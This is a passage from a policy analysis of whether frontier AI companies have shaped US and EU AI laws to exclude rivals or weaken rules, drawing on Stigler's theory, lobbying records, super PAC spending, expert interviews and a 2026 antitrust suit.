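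The small numbers also make any trend slow to detect. Suppose six serious developers would normally enter each year, and a law cuts that to three. Even without the law, three or fewer would enter in about 15% of years by chance. Over three years, 18 entrants would be expected without the law, and the chance of nine or fewer would be only about 1.5%. An assessor would therefore need around three years of data to detect a halving of entry, and much longer to detect a smaller effect.

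Researchers could compare companies on either side of the $500 million revenue threshold, before and after Illinois's audits begin in January 2028. This would be better than using foreign developers as a comparison group, because most of them also sell in California or New York, just as many non-European app developers had European users. Since so few companies are near the threshold, interviews and dated internal documents may be more useful than statistics. A 2027 board paper showing that a company canceled a training run because no auditor was available would be stronger evidence that regulation protects incumbents than a small rise in market concentration.

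## Testing whether incumbents have shaped the rules for their own benefit

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. A charge of capture therefore needs evidence of both the harm and the influence. Evidence that a rule keeps competitors out isn't enough, because a rule can have that effect without any company planning it. Evidence of lobbying isn't enough either, because companies can fail to get the rules they want, or can lobby for laws that serve the public.

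### Why companies might want regulation

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation because they want it, and that it mainly serves them. Control over entry is often worth more to an industry than a subsidy, because existing firms would have to share the subsidy with every newcomer it attracted. Stigler predicted that any industry with enough political power would try to control entry. One example was American aviation, where the regulator had not allowed any new trunk airlines since 1938.

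Stigler also tested whether rules followed economic interests. In the early 1930s, railroads were losing short-distance freight to trucks, and states with shorter average rail hauls tended to set stricter truck weight limits. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad. A heavy truck does the same damage to roads either way, so concern for the roads can't explain that difference.

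According to a critique in ProMarket, Stigler overclaimed. In the economist Sam Peltzman's milder version of Stigler's theory, summarised in Conversable Economist (2022), a rule can improve health or safety and still favour large firms, as drug testing requirements do. So a frontier AI law that helps incumbents may still leave the public better off.

*Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) explains why a law can have both principled and self-interested supporters. Baptists wanted bars closed on Sundays for moral reasons, while bootleggers wanted the bars' customers. In AI, safety campaigners could be the Baptists and a large developer the bootlegger, though one company can have both motives. Opponents of regulation can form the same kind of coalition, with open-source volunteers who object on principle and investors protecting their portfolios.

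Steven Salop and David Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) adds that a company gains from a rule that costs it money only if the rule raises the market price by more than it raises the company's own cost per unit. Suppose a company with $20 billion in revenue spends $20 million a year on compliance, or 0.1% of revenue. If its rivals' higher costs push prices up by 0.5% and it keeps the same sales, it earns an extra $100 million and is $80 million better off. If prices rise by only 0.05%, it loses $10 million. The rivals don't have to leave the market, but they have to be big enough for their costs to affect prices.

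### Heavy rules and weak rules

Companies can benefit from rules that are too heavy or too weak. A company may seek heavy rules to hold back its rivals, which we can call exclusion, or weak rules to reduce its own burden, which we can call dilution. We would expect companies to behave differently in each case.

| | Exclusion | Dilution |
|---|---|---|
| Rules the company seeks | Licences, high fixed costs, techniques that only it has mastered | Voluntary commitments, fewer audits, lower penalties |
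| Thresholds it seeks | Low enough to cover its challengers | High or narrow enough to leave it out |
| Its allies | Other incumbents | Most of the industry, large and small |
| Its private lobbying | At least as strict as its public position | Weaker than its public position |
| Likely result | Fewer competitors and higher prices | Less safety, with little effect on entry |

The same fact can count against the exclusion theory and for the dilution theory. When California raised S.B. 53's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, it freed some possible challengers from the heavier duties, which is evidence against exclusion. But the change would fit dilution if a company with revenue between those figures had asked for it. An assessor should choose which theory to test before looking at the evidence, because a critic who switches between them can find capture in almost any law.

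Companies may also want the law to require what they already do. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that this would spare large companies new spending while forcing competitors to catch up. S.B. 53 could be an example of this mild form of exclusion, since leading developers had published safety policies long before it passed. But the advantage is tiny and would hardly justify the cost of a lobbying campaign. In the earlier hypothetical example of transparency costs under three state laws, a newcomer to the upper tier paid $165,000 a year more than an established developer.

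### What companies have asked for

In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above some level of capability. Licensing is the regime most likely to keep newcomers out, so his proposal is the best single piece of evidence that incumbents have sought rules that exclude competitors. But Altman also said that the rules should not hold back smaller companies or open-source projects. In June 2023, *Time* reported that OpenAI had been lobbying in Europe to keep general-purpose models out of the AI Act's high-risk category. This was an effort to dilute the rules, and it fits the observation by Wei and colleagues that many companies support regulation much less in private than in public.

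OpenAI later turned against licensing. In May 2025, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. If OpenAI had wanted licensing to keep out competitors, it would have had more reason to want it by then, because it was richer and had more rivals. But it also had more products that a regulator could delay.

The largest companies mostly opposed S.B. 1047 in 2024, although critics called the bill a gift to them. Google and Meta opposed it, as did OpenAI, which argued in a letter to Senator Wiener that the federal government should regulate frontier models and that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was then a year old, supported it. If the bill were a way for incumbents to exclude competitors, we would expect nearly the reverse, with incumbents in favour and newcomers against.

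In July 2024, Anthropic wrote that it would support the bill if legislators dropped a planned state agency for frontier models and limited lawsuits over poor precautions to cases where harm had happened or was imminent. Legislators made most of the changes it wanted. In August, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that he was not certain. The changes reduced Anthropic's exposure, so they are consistent with dilution. Anthropic said it wanted them because nobody yet knew which precautions worked best, and independent researchers such as Schuett and colleagues have made similar arguments for flexible rules.

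In August 2025, OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as compliant with state law if they signed the EU's Code of Practice or had a safety agreement with a federal agency. This would have reduced paperwork, but a federal agreement might have required much less than the state law. Anthropic endorsed California's S.B. 53 the following month. By August 2026, OpenAI was asking California to widen the law.

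New York's RAISE Act may be a case of dilution. An early version required large developers to have a yearly independent audit, but the final law does not. Every covered company benefits from the change. Industry groups lobbied against the bill as a whole, but that doesn't establish who asked legislators to remove the audit requirement, or whether legislators would have removed it anyway. A dated letter proposing the deletion would be far better evidence.

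In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI supported Illinois's S.B. 315, which does require audits, while much of the rest of the industry opposed it. This looks more like exclusion than most of the record does. But the possible gain is small, because by the earlier estimate an audit would cost a large rival almost nothing relative to its revenue. A company just above the revenue threshold would pay at most 0.6% of its revenue, which makes it a more plausible target, but there are few such companies.

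TechSpot reported on a confidential Anthropic draft that would let the government block a release only over very serious harm. The draft is also hard to explain as exclusion, because a company trying to keep rivals off the market would presumably want the government to have broader power to block releases. The narrow power protects Anthropic's own releases too, so the draft is easier to explain as dilution or as a sincere attempt to limit government discretion.

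### David Sacks's charge against Anthropic

In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups. Amodei replied a week later that S.B. 53 exempted companies with revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had no reason to harm start-ups because they were among its most important customers.

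The point about the exemption is mostly right, although a start-up above the compute threshold still has to meet the lighter duties. The point about customers is weaker, because start-ups that buy access to Claude aren't the same companies as start-ups that train competing models, and a supplier can want many customers and few competitors.

A bigger problem with Sacks's charge is that the law he had in mind can hardly exclude anyone. In the earlier test of entry, transparency duties didn't keep out even a small follower. Anthropic might still hope that a light law leads to a heavy one. An assessor could check by looking for Anthropic documents that propose later steps and judging whether those steps would burden challengers more than Anthropic.

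Accusers can have financial interests too. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies whose accusations of capture seem to serve their own interests, citing Andreessen Horowitz as one example. An investor in AI start-ups gains if legislators come to see every safety rule as protection for incumbents. That interest doesn't make the accusation wrong, but it is as good a reason to check the accusation as Anthropic's interest is to check the reply.

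### Political spending

AI companies, their executives and their investors have funded both sides of the argument. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates. The figures for the two main networks come from Citation Needed's tracker of federal filings (*Leading the Future*, as of early December, and *Public First*, as of October 22), and the figure for Meta comes from The Reform Compass' *Paying for Power*.

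| Network | Stated aim | Super PACs' money | Spent on federal races | Main known donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light regulation under one national law that overrides state laws | $80.8 million raised | $37.6 million in 50 races | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $50 million; OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25 million |
| Public First | Stronger safeguards | $12.9 million raised | $23.3 million in 14 races | Amodei and five Anthropic employees, about $3.2 million |
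| Meta's super PACs | Support for state lawmakers friendly to AI | More than $65 million | Focused on state races | Meta |

Public First's spending exceeds its listed donations, probably because committees report election spending faster than they report income. The table also leaves out Public First Action, the non-profit behind the network, which doesn't have to name its donors. The non-profit had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported in February that Anthropic's contribution is at least $20 million. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) notes that Anthropic has given the non-profit money on condition that none of it goes to elections. The condition may have less effect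 than it appears to, because a gift that pays for a group's other work frees its remaining money for campaigns.

Most of the known spending has gone toward lighter rules, which is more consistent with incumbents diluting the rules than using them to exclude rivals. The donors also include investors in young companies, so incumbents aren't the only ones trying to shape the law. Anthropic's spending on the other side fits exclusion and a sincere belief in regulation equally well.

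Spending doesn't show that the donors got what they wanted. The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, where Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent $13.2 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Sledge found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races as of late October. Money spent on candidates who are almost certain to win can't change many results, but it may earn goodwill with future legislators.

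Lobbying is less visible than campaign advertising. The Reform Compass, citing the campaign group Issue One, reports that Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI hired 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026. The total covers all their lobbying, including on taxes and chip exports, so by itself it is weak evidence of how much they lobby on safety rules.

### What experts said in interviews

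Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewees were congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. None worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. The researchers asked what each kind of company wanted from AI policy and showed interviewees a list of ways to influence it. Two researchers independently sorted the answers into categories.

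Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three mentioned companies using regulation against competitors, and two of those doubted that this applied. One thought companies weren't yet seeking moats because they had not turned AI into a successful business. Another said the idea of regulatory barriers to entry did not apply to "billion-dollar training runs". Most experts did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy.

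Interviewees often named subtle channels of influence. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and donations in 4. Agenda-setting includes promoting a company's own safety policy as the model for regulation, or persuading officials to focus on some harms and ignore others.

The interviews are good evidence of how influence works and what informed people worried about. They can't show how common capture is, because the sample is small and the researchers chose experts partly through their own contacts. The experts also disagreed about what regulation is for, naming 14 different goals, so they might not agree on whether a given law was captured. The interviews predate the first American frontier law and the super PACs, and one expert's argument that AI companies had no successful business to protect is clearly out of date.

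### Counting capture in news stories

The often-cited figure of 249 cases of capture by the AI industry comes from a study by Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They drew up a list of 27 mechanisms, such as lobbying, political donations and hiring former officials, and looked for them in 100 news articles. AI Accountability Lab summarises the study under the same title.

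According to the lab's summary, the articles all appeared around four events between 2023 and 2025, but only 75 came from a search around those events. The researchers started with 24,629 search results, kept only Reuters stories on AI regulation, and sampled 75. The other 25 came from articles the researchers had shared with one another, and they say these were deliberately chosen to concern both regulation and "narrative capture".

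The choice of articles made a big difference to the results. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles the researchers picked themselves but only 3% of the Reuters sample. Hiring between government and industry appeared in 24% of the hand-picked articles and 5% of the Reuters sample. The hand-picked articles supplied 79 of the 249 instances, about 3.2 each, compared with 2.3 for each Reuters article.

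Two people labelled each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same mechanisms for 44 and none of the same mechanisms for 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any label they couldn't agree on. Discussion corrects oversights, but such low initial agreement suggests that another team could reach a very different total.

The study also counts attempts at influence, whether or not they changed a rule, and conduct that has little to do with frontier safety. Some of the most frequent mechanisms involve breaking or misreading existing laws, including those on copyright, privacy and employment. Many of the 249 instances wouldn't be capture under the definition Wei and colleagues use. Birhane and colleagues say they do not try to measure how much capture occurs.

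The study's list of mechanisms is still a useful guide to what an assessor should look for. The most common arguments it found were that regulation stifles innovation and creates red tape. Both are arguments for weaker rules, so the study gives more support to dilution than to exclusion. But Reuters stories may simply report public complaints about regulation more often than private requests for stricter rules.

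### The dispute over slowing down

In 2026, critics accused AI companies of wanting a cartel. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that chatbot subscribers had sued the four companies on September 18, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work need not wait for a waiver.

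The suspicion has some basis. If an agreement let Anthropic cut its spending on computing and infrastructure by 10%, the company would save about $1 billion a quarter at its recent rate of spending, and customers would wait longer for better models. Those savings would be thousands of times more than it could gain from a transparency law that burdens its rivals.

The companies argue that they need to coordinate for safety. A developer that slows down alone may lose customers to a less careful rival, and its lawyers may warn it not to discuss release plans with competitors. An antitrust waiver would address both problems. The leading companies would also take a commercial risk by slowing down, because Meta and Chinese developers could catch up. A profitable cartel would therefore need some way to hold back outsiders, such as a law, and a proposal that included one would deserve much more suspicion.

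The lawsuit may not settle whether regulatory capture occurred, whatever its result. Under American antitrust law, similar public statements by competitors don't by themselves prove an agreement. Companies also have broad protection when they ask the government for a law, even one that would hurt their competitors. The Supreme Court established this in 1961, in a case about railroads that had campaigned for laws against truckers. The companies could therefore win the case and still have lobbied for a rule that harms the public.

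The fact that Amodei made his request publicly doesn't show it was harmless, since Stigler's industries also obtained their protection openly. The terms of a waiver matter more. Letting companies share test results and reports of dangerous behaviour would pose little threat to competition, but letting them agree on release dates, prices or computing budgets would pose a serious one. Most of the antitrust experts who responded in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could clarify which safety discussions are lawful without protecting companies that went further.

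### Evidence stronger than support for a rule

A company's support for a rule is weak evidence of capture because a sincere company would probably support it too. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 30% chance that a company's main aim is to hurt its rivals. Suppose also that a company with that aim would support the rule 90% of the time, and a sincere one 80% of the time. Learning that the company supports the rule would raise the assessor's estimate to only about 33%.

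Suppose an assessor starts with a 30% chance that a company is trying to hurt its rivals, and the company then asks for a clause that burdens them but adds nothing to safety. If a company trying to hurt its rivals would do this half the time, and a sincere one 5% of the time, the chance rises to 81%. These probabilities are invented, but they illustrate why an assessor should look for behaviour that a sincere company would seldom show.

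Several kinds of evidence could meet that standard:

- A draft in which a company inserted a technical requirement that only its own products met.
- Private lobbying against an exemption for small developers that the company supported in public.
- An internal memo that values a rule by the number of competitors it would remove.
- An official who weakened a duty and then took a job with a company that benefited.
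- Enforcement that falls mainly on newcomers when incumbents have committed similar violations.

Wei and colleagues give an example that comes fairly close to showing capture. Cédric O, a former French minister, joined Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the EU AI Act that would have exempted the company. The person, the provision and the beneficiary are all known, but an assessor would still have to show that the lobbying changed the final text and that the change harmed the public. Mistral was also a challenger at the time, so the case would show a newcomer weakening the rules rather than incumbents using them to keep competitors out.

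Stigler's method of matching rules to interests is difficult to apply to frontier AI laws because there are so few of them. He could compare weight limits in 48 states, but only three states have frontier AI laws, and New York and Illinois largely followed California. Comparing successive drafts of the laws would give more information. For each change, an assessor could record who asked for it, which companies it helped and whether legislators gave another reason for it.

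### Safeguards

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is especially likely where technology changes quickly, companies know more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources, and it counts AI among its main examples. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that capture doesn't require corruption, because officials who know less than the companies they regulate find it hard not to defer to them.

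Governments can reduce that dependence by employing their own technical experts. At AVERI's figure of $464,000 per person, a team of 20 would cost about $9.3 million a year, a quarter of what Leading the Future spent on the 2026 federal races. But the experts have to be independent. Wei and colleagues found that companies sometimes help fund technical posts in government, and one former congressional staffer said more technical expertise makes the most extreme regulation less likely. That effect may improve the law or weaken it, and outsiders can better judge which if they know who pays the experts' salaries.

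Disclosure of lobbying is cheaper, but most of the experts interviewed doubted it would be enough. A list of meetings shows who met whom but not what they asked for. It would be more useful to publish the wording that companies propose, along with the legislature's reason for accepting or rejecting it. Disclosure rules would also have to cover non-profits. The two main networks told CNBC (2026) that they had raised more than $200 million, but the filings in the table account for only about $94 million.

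Waiting periods before officials can join companies they regulated would limit one conflict of interest. They would also make it harder to recruit people who understand frontier models, so governments might have to pay more or apply the longest waits only to officials who write or enforce the rules. Civil society groups and small developers need access to officials before a bill is drafted, because large companies may already have settled what the law is about by the time of a public hearing.
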